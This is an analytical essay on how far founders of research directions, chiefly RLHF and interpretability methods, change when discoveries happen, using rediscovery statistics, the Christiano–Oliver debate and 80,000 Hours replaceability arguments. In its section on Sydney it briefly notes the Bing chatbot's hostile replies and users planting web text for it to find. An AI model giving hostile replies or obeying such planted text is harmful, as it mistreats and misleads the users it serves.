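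The protein row probably overstates the chance of rediscovery because it assumes that every project faces the same risk. Suppose instead that one project in ten has close rivals and a rediscovery rate of 0.8 per year, while the other nine have a rate of 0.01. The average rate is about 0.09. If every project had that average rate, only 17% would go unrepeated for 20 years, but with the mixture 74% would, because the crowded projects are repeated quickly and most of the others aren't repeated within that time. A study that measures only how often scientists lose races can't distinguish these two cases. The long tails that Li and colleagues found suggest that the mixture is closer to the truth.

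For estimating a founder's counterfactual impact, evidence about the kind of project they started is much more informative than the average rate of duplicate discovery across science.

### Ideas that look important attract rivals

The best clue to whether a discovery will be made twice is whether its importance was visible beforehand. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, predicted how many citations each protein structure would bring, using only facts available before anyone started work, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how promising a hypothetical project seemed. The researchers expected more competition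 for the more promising projects.

Clancy collects other supporting evidence. In the protein data, the group of similar proteins with the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. Patents that are more valuable by several measures are also more likely to block a later application. Citations are weaker evidence because a race may itself draw attention to a result, but that objection doesn't apply to predictions from facts known in advance.

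Clancy's rate of 10% a year for important ideas, about four times the ordinary 2.5%, is an illustration, not a measurement. If a promising idea were only 60% more likely to attract a rival, as in the comparison of proteins, the rate would be 4% a year, and the chance that nobody repeated the work in 20 years would be 44%. The most promising ideas may well attract far more rivals than that. There is good evidence that visible importance raises the rate, but much weaker evidence about how much.

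In Clancy's view, the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but didn't look important at the time. Few people try them, so if one researcher gives up, it may be a very long time before another succeeds. The impact of a founder in AI safety therefore depends partly on what other capable people thought of the idea before it worked. If they had heard of it and found it unpromising, the rediscovery rate was probably low, even if dozens of groups work on it now. A founder's claim that the idea was obviously important all along is a reason to estimate a smaller impact.

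Rivalry also affects the quality of the work. Researchers finished the high-potential protein structures more than two months sooner than the low-potential ones, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. This difference was smaller among federally funded groups that cared less about publishing first, which suggests that haste was a cause, not just the difficulty of important proteins. If the same happens in AI safety, when several groups race to start a direction, the first version may be poor. A more careful version a few months later could have been better for the field.

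### Communities that could not read each other

A cleaner test of rediscovery would keep two groups of scientists apart and see how much of each other's work they duplicated. The First World War came close to this, and research on the two sides drifted apart. But four years is too short to distinguish a low rate of rediscovery from a high one. After four years, about 90% of one side's results would have no counterpart on the other at a rate of 2.5% a year, and about two-thirds would have none at 10%, so the drift is consistent with either rate.

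The Cold War lasted long enough to be more informative. Suppose a Soviet mathematician proved something in 1950 and no American could read the proof. At a rediscovery rate of 2–3% a year, the chance that no American had found it by 1990 is 30–45%, compared with under 2% at a rate of 10% a year. When contact resumed, American mathematicians found much that was new to them in Soviet work, and their citations to it rose sharply. This evidence fits the lower rates better, at least for the kind of result that specialists notice.

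Borjas and Doran's history also includes an example closer to a research direction. Vladimir Arnold, a member of Kolmogorov's school, solved Hilbert's thirteenth problem and started the field of symplectic topology. Borjas and Doran think Americans neglected the school's subfields because America had nobody like Kolmogorov and Arnold. If they are right, talent and time were not enough to produce the same directions, since America had plenty of able mathematicians.

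The isolation was never complete, though, and the most important results may have spread between the two countries. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that stayed inside the country and counting how many had an American counterpart. That would give a rate of duplication for important work over decades, which none of the other studies provides.

### Parallel results in AI safety

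None of these rates comes from AI safety, but the field has had some near-simultaneous results. Several of the clearest are from 2023 and concern the internal activity of language models.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item corresponds to one recognisable concept. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. About three weeks later Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a very small language model and studied the results in great detail.

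Three weeks is too short for either team to have copied the other's experiments, but they did not arrive at the idea separately. In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Chris Olah and others at Anthropic, argued that a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap, and discussed dictionary methods as a way to separate them. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders for this purpose. Sharkey later co-authored the September 2023 paper, and anyone at Anthropic could have read the interim report.

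Without Cunningham's team, the field would have had a similar result three weeks later. Without the 2022 Anthropic paper, both results might have come much later, because both teams were working on the problem as that paper had framed it. The two results are therefore good evidence that either team was replaceable once the problem had been framed, but almost no evidence about how replaceable the Anthropic researchers were.

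Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) argues that researchers can work independently of each other and still rely on what their field already knows. If they share the same background, it is unsurprising that they reach the same results, and other routes that nobody took might have been just as good.

Better evidence of independence comes from outside the safety community. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun used dictionary learning to interpret the internal activity of a language model. Their work had its own roots in neuroscience, since Olshausen had helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the brain represents images. Because their work came two years before the 2023 papers, someone would evidently have applied the method to language models without those papers. But large numbers of researchers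 took it up only after the 2023 papers appeared.

Activation steering is closer to a true multiple. It changes a model's behaviour without retraining, by adding a vector to the model's internal activity while it runs. In May 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues described a simple version on LessWrong. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and added the difference between the two sets of activity to the model's activity as it processed other text. In June, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard posted *Inference-Time Intervention*, which made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activity in directions associated with true statements.

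The two appeared less than a month apart, so the Harvard team had almost certainly begun before Turner's post. Li had edited the internal activity of a model trained on the board game Othello in 2022, and the Harvard work plausibly grew out of that research. Both teams could draw on a decade of research in which people added and subtracted vectors for words. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already published *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* in 2022. It seems very likely that researchers would have been steering models by the end of 2023 without any one of these groups.

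In October 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues and Roee Hendel and colleagues also separately posted papers with the same finding, within days of each other. Both found that a language model shown a few examples of a task forms a compact vector for that task, and that inserting this vector makes the model perform the task without any examples.

These cases show that close duplication happens in the field, but the list has the same weakness as Ogburn and Thomas's. All the cases come from interpretability, a popular area in which many teams experiment on the same public models. A proper estimate would take a random sample of safety results and search for independent versions of each, including unpublished ones.

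Publication habits would complicate even that. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. AI safety researchers, by contrast, often post plans and half-finished results. This steers potential rivals to other work, so some discoveries that would have been made twice are made only once. It also gives the same idea to several teams in the same month, who then produce near-duplicates that are not independent. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

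### Why a direction may have a different rate

Single results can be rediscovered at a far higher rate than whole research directions, as the sparse autoencoders illustrate. Suppose that once a direction exists, each of its obvious results has a rediscovery rate of 1 per year, so a missing result takes a year to turn up on average. Suppose also that without the founder, somebody else would have started the direction at a rate of 0.1 per year. The average wait for the result would then be eleven years, ten for the direction to start and one for the result. Anybody who looked only at races within the existing direction would conclude that the founder had saved about a year.

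The studies of duplicate papers and patents also don't measure whether anyone builds on a result. They would count a rediscovery that nobody followed up, even though it would not have started a research direction in the founder's absence. The 2021 work on dictionary learning, for example, had no follow-up for some time.

A research direction can start in many ways. Suppose that any of twenty different results could have drawn people into the same line of work, and that each has a 2.5% chance per year of being found. If the chances are independent, the probability that somebody finds at least one of them within a year is 40%. So even if nobody else would have written the founding paper, somebody else might still have started the direction. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same few people would probably be behind several of the results, so 40% is best treated as an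 upper bound for this example.

It's also harder to say when two people have started the same research direction. Hill and Stein chose to study proteins because each has essentially one right answer, which a second team can only confirm. They contrast this with economics, where several papers on the minimum wage can appear in quick succession without making each other redundant, because they use different methods and settings. Research directions are more like minimum wage studies, and whether two count as the same depends on how broadly they are described. Several groups started "controlling models through their internal activity" between 2022 and 2023, but perhaps only one started "steering with the difference between two prompts".

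For these reasons the measured rates are only a starting point. A rate of about 0.02 to 0.05 per year seems reasonable for a direction that capable outsiders had considered and found uninteresting. For a direction whose promise was widely visible, 0.1 to 0.5 is more plausible, and the rate could be higher still if other teams had already begun. These ranges are judgements, and evidence about what particular people were doing at the time could justify an estimate well outside them.

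## Was someone else about to do it? Learning from human feedback as a test case

The measured rates of rediscovery leave a wide range of estimates for any particular research direction. Narrowing that range requires looking at what other people were doing when the founders began, and how long they could have been pursuing the same direction. Learning from human feedback is a good test case because every large AI developer now uses it, and one of its founders has publicly argued with a critic about what would have happened without the early work.

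### Signs to look for in a history

Wentworth (2024), in *Leading The Parade*, compares many famous scientists to the person with the baton at the front of a marching band. If that person wandered down a side street, the band would probably carry on along the planned route. Wentworth thinks most celebrated discoveries would likewise have happened without the people credited with them, so fame is a poor guide to counterfactual impact.

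Wentworth's main exception is Claude Shannon's information theory. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid its foundations about twenty years earlier. As far as Wentworth knows, nobody else came close in that time, and no new instrument, data or demand explains Shannon's timing. He concludes that without Shannon the core ideas would probably have taken decades more. When two people make a discovery at once, or it comes soon after a new tool, he concludes that someone else would soon have made it. He also wants the answer as a rough length of time (months, years or decades) rather than a yes or no.

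Twenty years without a rediscovery is weaker evidence of a low rediscovery rate than it seems. The chance of a gap that long is 14% if the rate is 0.1 per year and 61% if it is 0.025. The gap therefore favours the lower rate by about four to one, or less if one picked Shannon because his gap was unusually long.

Wentworth later asked LessWrong readers for *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, because there are plenty of lists of discoveries that several people made independently, but apparently none of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. One reply objected that the second kind is hard to verify unless the world ignored the discovery for a long time, since its acceptance may have kept others from making it themselves. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity pass this test, because biologists neglected his 1866 paper for more than thirty years. But several botanists found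 the same laws on their own around 1900, so Mendel's being first changed rather little. Evidence of originality therefore tends to be strongest when the original work had little effect, and more ambiguous when a founder's work caught on at once.

Simultaneous discovery is ambiguous evidence too. A commenter on *Leading The Parade* doubted that more than about five people in Newton's time could have come up with calculus. If so, the fact that two of them did is weak evidence that it was inevitable. This matters if we ask what would have happened without both Newton and Leibniz, though it doesn't make Newton alone any less replaceable. In AI safety, we often need to ask what would have happened without either team, because two rival teams may owe their interest in a problem to the same small community.

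For a research direction, these considerations suggest five checks:

- Date the point at which the work became feasible, which usually means finding the last missing tool.
- Measure how long capable people then left it undone.
- Look for near misses, including groups in other fields who used other names for the same thing.
- Find out whether those groups would have been there without the founders.
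- Ask who else had both a reason to want the result and the means to get it.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but no program can compute a score for "a helpful answer". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people instead compare pairs of outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the first system then trains to get high scores from it.

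If the reward model gives two outputs the scores s₁ and s₂, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers the first is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

If two outputs have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers the first is 50%, and if the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. After training on a few thousand comparisons, the reward model can judge millions of outputs without further human input.

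In June 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used people's choices between short video clips to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, although nobody had written a reward function for the task.

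Christiano (2023) recounts how the work developed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He first wrote about the idea in 2015. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype with an older type of language model, but the results didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and started a larger team in 2018. That team published its first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). With 5,000 human comparisons, the team could make a model continue a text in a cheerful or descriptive style. Summarising took 60,000, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences. The human judges may have liked this only because they relied on simple rules of thumb.

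A follow-up paper brought the method close to commercial quality. OpenAI used it on GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, which it released in early 2022, and then on the model behind ChatGPT, which it released that November. In 2023 the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* called it the central method for fine-tuning leading language models. The genealogy counts 25 preprints for 2021 and 1,777 for 2025. The 2021 count is probably too low, because a search for the current name misses preprints that used "human preferences" or "reward learning" instead.

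### When the work became possible

For games and simulated robots, most of the necessary techniques were well established by 2017. Statisticians had used the comparison formula since the 1950s. In 2008 Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas trained a Tetris player on a person's signals of approval, and by 2012 several university groups were training simple agents from preferences. The last tool needed was deep reinforcement learning. DeepMind demonstrated it on Atari games in 2013, and researchers made it much more dependable over the next few years. The 2017 paper therefore came at most four years after the work became feasible, and perhaps only one or two.

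Christiano says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical. If so, the idea looked unpromising to capable outsiders, and such ideas usually have a low rediscovery rate. But his account covers only the people he spoke to, and the university groups disagreed with them.

For language, the missing tool was a model that had already learned much from ordinary text. The first GPT came out in June 2018 and Google's BERT in October. Böhm, Gao and colleagues happened to measure how much difference such a model made in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). They trained reward models on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and checked how closely the models' scores followed the ratings. The correlation was 0.32 and 0.35 with two older ways of representing text, and 0.51 with BERT in the same design. Standard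 automatic measures, which compare a summary with one that a person wrote, reached at most 0.33.

So before BERT, a learned reward of this kind was hardly better than the measures people already had. The threshold wasn't perfectly sharp, since a different design reached 0.40 without BERT and did worse with it. But the pattern fits the failure of Christiano's 2017 prototype and suggests the work on language became practical in late 2018. The first papers appeared within a year, which looks like "leading the parade" by Wentworth's test.

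The test is a little unfair to the OpenAI team, though. Irving's group started before the tools were good enough and spent much of its time building the infrastructure to train large language models in this way. A team that waited for the tools would have had to build that infrastructure afterwards. So founders who start too early can still gain some time, even when their first successful paper comes soon after a new tool.

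### Who else came close

In September 2017, three months after the backflip paper, Garrett Warnell and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas posted *Deep TAMER*, which trained a deep network to play Atari bowling from about fifteen minutes of a person's feedback. *Deep TAMER* extended the method that Stone, one of Warnell's colleagues on the paper, had used with Knox for Tetris. Three months is very little time to design, run and write up such a study in response to the backflip paper. The feedback was approval and disapproval instead of comparisons, but if the direction is "training deep networks on people's judgements of their behaviour", the founders were months ahead at most.

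The closest rival in language is Böhm's group, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University, whose paper appeared in the same month as OpenAI's. They trained reward models on human ratings and used the best one to train two summarising systems by reinforcement learning. Fitting the reward to comparisons, with the formula above, worked slightly better than predicting the ratings directly. On thirty news articles, readers gave their first system an average of 2.52 out of 3, against 2.27 for the better of two earlier systems. On twenty documents, their second system scored 2.20, against 1.75 for the same system with the standard reward. They also suggested using the idea for translation and dialogue.

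Their bibliography does not include the 2017 paper by Christiano and Leike. It does include their own earlier work on interactive summarising, and work by Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and others who trained translation systems on people's ratings. They may have known the 2017 paper without citing it, so this doesn't prove they worked independently. But they had their own reason to want a better reward, because the standard one measured word overlap with a reference summary and often failed to pick out the summaries people liked.

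In a similar project in mid-2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained chatbots on signs of approval in users' replies. At least three university groups were applying human feedback to language, so it seems very unlikely that the basic idea depended on OpenAI.

These groups lacked scale. Böhm and colleagues had ratings for only 500 articles and did not adjust BERT itself, because they had little data and adjusting it would have taken too much computing. They could not have tried the method on anything like GPT-3. To replace the OpenAI team, somebody would have had to bring the idea to a company with very large models, pay many people to make comparisons and persist through unimpressive early results. So the idea was available, but we can't tell from these near misses when a developer would have used it.

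### Whether the rival companies were independent

Christiano's critic in the comments on his post, whom he calls only Oliver, argued mainly from the fact that no other capabilities-focused lab except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT. He thought Anthropic shouldn't count, since many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, from mid-2020 to November 2022, which helps his argument.

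No unconnected company built the method in two and a half years, but this is only moderate evidence that they would have been slow to build it. If they would have built it at a rate of 0.5 per year, the chance that none did so in that time is 29%. At 0.1 per year it is 78%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of less than three. Few companies had a model of the right size during most of that time, so few could have built the method. On the other hand, OpenAI had published its method, so a company that wanted it only had to copy it.

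Oliver's factual claim also needs correcting. In September 2022 DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. But Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and was a senior author of that work, and DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper. Three companies had the method before ChatGPT came out, and all three got it from the same small group of people. Anyone who counted them as three independent discoveries would badly overestimate how inevitable the method was.

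Google's own language researchers are a better test, and their work is evidence for Christiano's counterfactual impact. For the chatbot LaMDA, which Google described in January 2022, they asked crowdworkers to rate answers, trained the model to predict the ratings, and used the predictions to filter and rank its responses. They used human judgements on a large scale, but without reinforcement learning.

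Christiano's main candidate for a replacement was John Schulman. Kara Manke of UC Berkeley confirms that Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Christiano argued that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway, and would "pretty obviously" have worked on learning from human feedback or done something equally good. Oliver replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might not have worked on the method if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

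Schulman confirmed part of the story in May 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him and that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3. By then, another team at the same company had been applying human feedback to language models for two years. The interview is good evidence about when Schulman would have started, but much weaker evidence about what he would have built without that team's example.

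If Schulman had started building the same thing in the second half of 2020, his team might have needed six months to a year and a half to produce its first paper. Irving's team took one to two years, but Schulman's would have had a better model and better infrastructure. The first version at a large developer would then have come between early 2021 and early 2022, roughly one and a half to two and a half years after the actual one.

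### Who else had a reason to want it

By early 2022, everybody who sold language models had a reason to train them with human feedback. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post from soon after the release, argued that this should interest even people who care only about capabilities, because a model a hundred times smaller is far cheaper to run.

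In 2017 nobody had a language model worth selling in this way. Christiano says his team did the work before it was commercially important, and that others "would have got [it] done later when it mattered". If he is right, the rediscovery rate was low at first and rose steeply once large models existed.

A rising rate can greatly shorten the expected wait. Suppose the rate was 0.1 per year for the three years up to GPT-3 and 0.7 afterwards. The expected wait from 2017 is about 3.7 years. Someone who estimated the rate correctly in 2017 but assumed it would stay the same would have expected to wait ten years. Founders who accurately recall how little interest there was when they began may still overstate the time gained, because interest was about to grow for reasons unrelated to them.

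### What ChatGPT would have been without it

Oliver cared more about what RLHF had done than about who else would have invented it. He thought RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

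Christiano thought the method had made only a modest difference. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its users and had made it easy for anyone to try. The public also hadn't noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He expected ordinary supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of good dialogue, would have had much the same effect. He added that the public would have noticed the improvement eventually, probably by the release of GPT-4, which came less than four months after ChatGPT.

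Two similar models that OpenAI released in 2022 provided a natural experiment on how much reinforcement learning helped. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate those of its own outputs that people had rated highest, and trained the newer text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. The two text-davinci models may have differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

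The other experiment was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Oliver relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had used only supervised training. If so, he argued, a chatbot needed RLHF to be a product a company could sell. One reply was that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF, did not. A commenter also noted that Sydney could search the web and that users were deliberately planting text for it to find. I put little weight on Sydney as evidence in either direction.

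Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Training a model to imitate its own most highly rated outputs is also learning from human feedback, and some commenters would call it a kind of reinforcement learning. Schulman told Patel that a single round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough to make ChatGPT, but that several rounds in which people edited the model's answers could have come "pretty close". So the world could have managed for some time without the direction if it is defined as reinforcement learning against a reward model. Defined more broadly as training models on people's judgements of their outputs, it was needed, but several groups were already doing it.

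### Weeks, dollars and variance

The two eventually estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Oliver put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, counting spending inside large companies. Christiano had assumed a narrower definition, but under Oliver's he was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2–5%. He guessed that this increase would bring powerful AI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. His overall estimate was 1–4 weeks. Oliver's was 8–16 weeks, because he thought this money would go to the most dangerous kind of research and do three to five times as much to speed it up. He also saw some chance of a much larger effect through competition between companies.

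That multiplier accounts for most of the gap. The estimates also concern the release of a product, and the method caused only part of that effect. Oliver estimates that the method's share is at least half, or 4–8 weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time, and had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but he called both wild guesses.

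Before they agreed on definitions, Christiano had raised a more general objection. Many things affected investment in AI, including OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders and the surprising success of the underlying technology. He argued that if each had as large an effect as Oliver claimed for ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment.

A later comment in the thread pointed out that this is statistically wrong. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but their effects don't add up to the total standard deviation. Suppose that a hundred independent factors each push investment up or down by $10 billion. Each has a variance of 100 (in squared billions), so the total variance is 10,000 and the standard deviation is $100 billion. The hundred effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, even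 though every estimate is correct. Oliver had guessed that investment varies by about half from year to year, or $100–250 billion. An effect of $10 billion would explain only 0.2–1% of that variance.

So the objection neither rules out nor supports Oliver's figure. Claimed effects can also add up to more than the total when several parties were each necessary, as when a founder and a funder both claim the whole effect of a joint project. Christiano's other suggestion, asking how many dollars of investment moved forward and by how long, is more useful. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement in March 2023, ChatGPT moved that investment forward by a few months, and counting the whole $10 billion greatly overstates its effect.

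### What later evidence settles

Supervised training went further than Oliver expected. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities presented LIMA, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases. This makes it hard to maintain that no sellable chatbot was possible without RLHF. It doesn't show that somebody would have made an equally good one in 2022, because LIMA's underlying model was newer and by 2023 people knew what a good chatbot looked like.

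Developers nevertheless kept using the method and its descendants, which suggests that it was worth the effort. We can't infer from its spread after 2022 whether they would have found it by themselves, because they had all seen ChatGPT and OpenAI had published the method.

The evidence on benefits is less favorable to the founders. Christiano had wanted RLHF early mainly so that researchers could move on to harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people cannot check. One proposal was debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He expected such methods to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did poorly with GPT-3 and started to succeed only with later models.

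He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of the early work. Researchers could have waited for other people to build RLHF anyway, and meanwhile studied approaches that work with smaller models. If the follow-up work needed models that didn't exist before 2022, and somebody else would have built RLHF by then, starting in 2017 gained little or no time for the purpose he cared about most. The early start may still have helped in other ways. It trained people who could turn a theoretical proposal into a working system, and it may have steered companies towards a method in which they can change the reward, instead of a collection of improvised fixes.

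The plausible delay depends heavily on which description one chooses:

| What somebody else would have had to do | Main evidence | Plausible delay without the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Train deep networks in games from human feedback | The Texas and Army group, three months later | Months |
| Learn a reward from ratings of text, on a small scale | The Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan group, in the same month | None to a few months |
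| Build the method at a developer with large models | Schulman's move to language models after GPT-3 | One and a half to two and a half years |
| Release a chatbot that impresses the public | Supervised alternatives, and the approach of GPT-4 | None to about a year |
| Get harder forms of supervision to work | Their failure with models as small as GPT-3 | Little or none |

These delay estimates are judgements. The third is the most uncertain because it depends on what Schulman would have done at a company with a different history. If he had chosen another method, the delay could have been longer, though a good substitute would have made the delay matter less.

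### How such histories mislead

It is hard to see why anyone doubted a method once everybody uses it. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, an online summary of a later interview, Schulman thinks that a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019 "with full hindsight". The computing available then may have been enough, but Schulman himself was not convinced by GPT-2 in 2019, and he knew more about the subject than almost anybody. The date when work became feasible is only the earliest that somebody could have done it, and people without hindsight often take years longer.

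Hindsight can also make founders look more original than they were. They remember the colleagues who told them their idea would never work, and may never have heard of a group in another department that was trying the same thing. The Darmstadt paper, for example, is easy to miss in a search of only the safety literature. The best protection is to rely on what people wrote before the outcome was known, such as research proposals, reviews and job advertisements, and to search for the terms other fields used.

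Asking a language model for the answer introduces another bias. When Wentworth tried this with GPT-4, its answers described nearly every discovery as close to inevitable, usually with the same generic argument about multiple discovery. It was more useful for suggesting rivals, which he then had to check.

Most of what is known about the early history of RLHF comes from Christiano, who was defending his work against the charge that it had done harm and so had a reason to estimate its effect on AI progress as small. Oliver also had a stake, since he had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercial use. He recalled that Christiano used to expect a small commercial effect because profit-minded researchers would otherwise have been working on it already, but he admitted that he might be misremembering. Neither man's memory of old conversations is strong evidence. Statements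 against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, and the best example in the thread is Christiano's admission that one could have waited.

People are also tempted to call their work inevitable when they discuss its harms and counterfactual when they discuss its benefits. Oliver made a similar complaint. Some of the people who told him that RLHF would do little to make AI more commercial had also told him that it probably wouldn't happen without them. The remedy is to use the same estimate of the time gained for both harms and benefits. If the founders brought the method forward by two years, they are responsible for two more years of whatever good and harm it did.

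Christiano's defence is more consistent than that complaint suggests. He held that RLHF mattered little commercially while only his team was working on it, so having it early did little harm, and safety researchers could use the head start. The same two years could therefore bring more benefit than harm. But the follow-up work failed, which removes much of the benefit from those years. Likewise, if his critics hold the founders responsible for bringing chatbots to market early, they also have to credit them with any dangerous requests that models refused in the meantime because of this training.

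## Whether another founder would have stepped in

In the history of RLHF, the estimate of how long a large developer would have taken without the founders rested mostly on one possible replacement, John Schulman. Replaceability is how much of a person's contribution someone else would have made without them. Most thinking about it concerns ordinary jobs, and some of that applies to people who start research directions, but a founder's replacement is much harder to identify than an employee's.

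### The surgeon and the runner-up

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, popularised the argument with the example of a surgeon who performs a hundred life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired somebody else, who would have saved many of the same patients. The surgeon's counterfactual impact is therefore less than a hundred lives.

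In 2015, 80,000 Hours published a correction, *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. The organisation still accepted the argument but thought people were drawing two bad conclusions from it. Some took harmful jobs because somebody else would do the same harm anyway, and others dismissed jobs at good nonprofits because another applicant would do the same good. The argument shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks. Half of a big benefit is still a big benefit, and the same goes for harm.

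80,000 Hours gave three reasons why the reduction may be modest. The employer may find nobody else suitable at that salary and leave the post empty. The person who gets the job is usually the best candidate, sometimes by a wide margin. And the runner-up can do something else useful.

Suppose a job is worth 10 units of good when the best candidate does it and 8 when the runner-up does, with a 20% chance that the runner-up would have declined and left the post empty. Counting only this job, the best candidate's impact is 10 − 0.8 × 8, or 3.6 units. But if the runner-up now takes another job and does 2 units more good there than whoever would otherwise have had it, the impact rises by 0.8 × 2, to 5.2 units. Each of these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so 80,000 Hours now suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

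The organisation also apologised for sometimes suggesting that the direct impact of a job is typically near zero. It feared that this had discouraged people from working at valuable organisations, including itself.

### Comparing yourself with the right person

There are at least four ways to count what a person adds by taking a job. The naive view counts everything they produce. The single-comparison view subtracts what the next candidate would have produced in the same job. The replacement-level view subtracts what the least able person who could still get a job in the field would have produced. The whole-world view counts the changes in everybody's output, which is the person's counterfactual impact.

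The single-comparison view leaves out what happens to the other candidates. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces these effects. If a programmer joins charity A, the runner-up can join charity B, which would otherwise have hired somebody weaker. The weaker candidate then goes to charity C and takes the place of somebody who was hardly qualified. Each charity gets a slightly better programmer than it would have had.

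If the jobs are equally important, the small gains add up to something simple. Call the programmers' abilities a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, from best to worst, and suppose there are n jobs. The total gain from the best programmer is

(a₁ − a₂) + (a₂ − a₃) + … + (aₙ − aₙ₊₁) = a₁ − aₙ₊₁

On the replacement-level view, the middle terms cancel, leaving the difference between the best programmer and the first one who fails to get a job.

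Comparing the best person only with the runner-up is especially misleading in a small field. Suppose one field has 100 equally important jobs, and ability starts at 10 and drops by 0.05 from each person to the next. A second field has 10 equally important jobs, and ability starts at 10 and drops by 0.5. The first person without a job has an ability of 5 in both fields, so each field loses 5 units if its best person leaves. Comparing only with the runner-up would put the loss at 0.05 in the large field and 0.5 in the small one, wrongly suggesting that the best person matters ten times as much in the small field.

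A computer simulation shows how often this would change people's choices. It gives each field a random set of people, who differ in talent, and of jobs, which differ in how much a given person can get done in them. The most talented people get the best jobs. The simulation then picks one employed person at random from each field, treats the two as the same person's prospects in field A and field B, and records which field each view would choose. It does this 10,000 times for each pair of fields:

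| How field A differs from field B | Naive | Single comparison | Replacement level | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 50% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| More talented people | 70% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Ten times as many people and jobs | 51% | 26% | 53% | 49% |
| Five times as many people for the same number of jobs | 68% | 56% | 56% | 57% |

The percentages show how often each view chose field A. When A was a larger copy of B, the single comparison chose A 26% of the time, although A was the better choice in about 49% of cases, so the single comparison must have been wrong in at least 23% of the runs. In the other three rows, the single comparison did about as well as the replacement-level view, and the naive view made larger errors.

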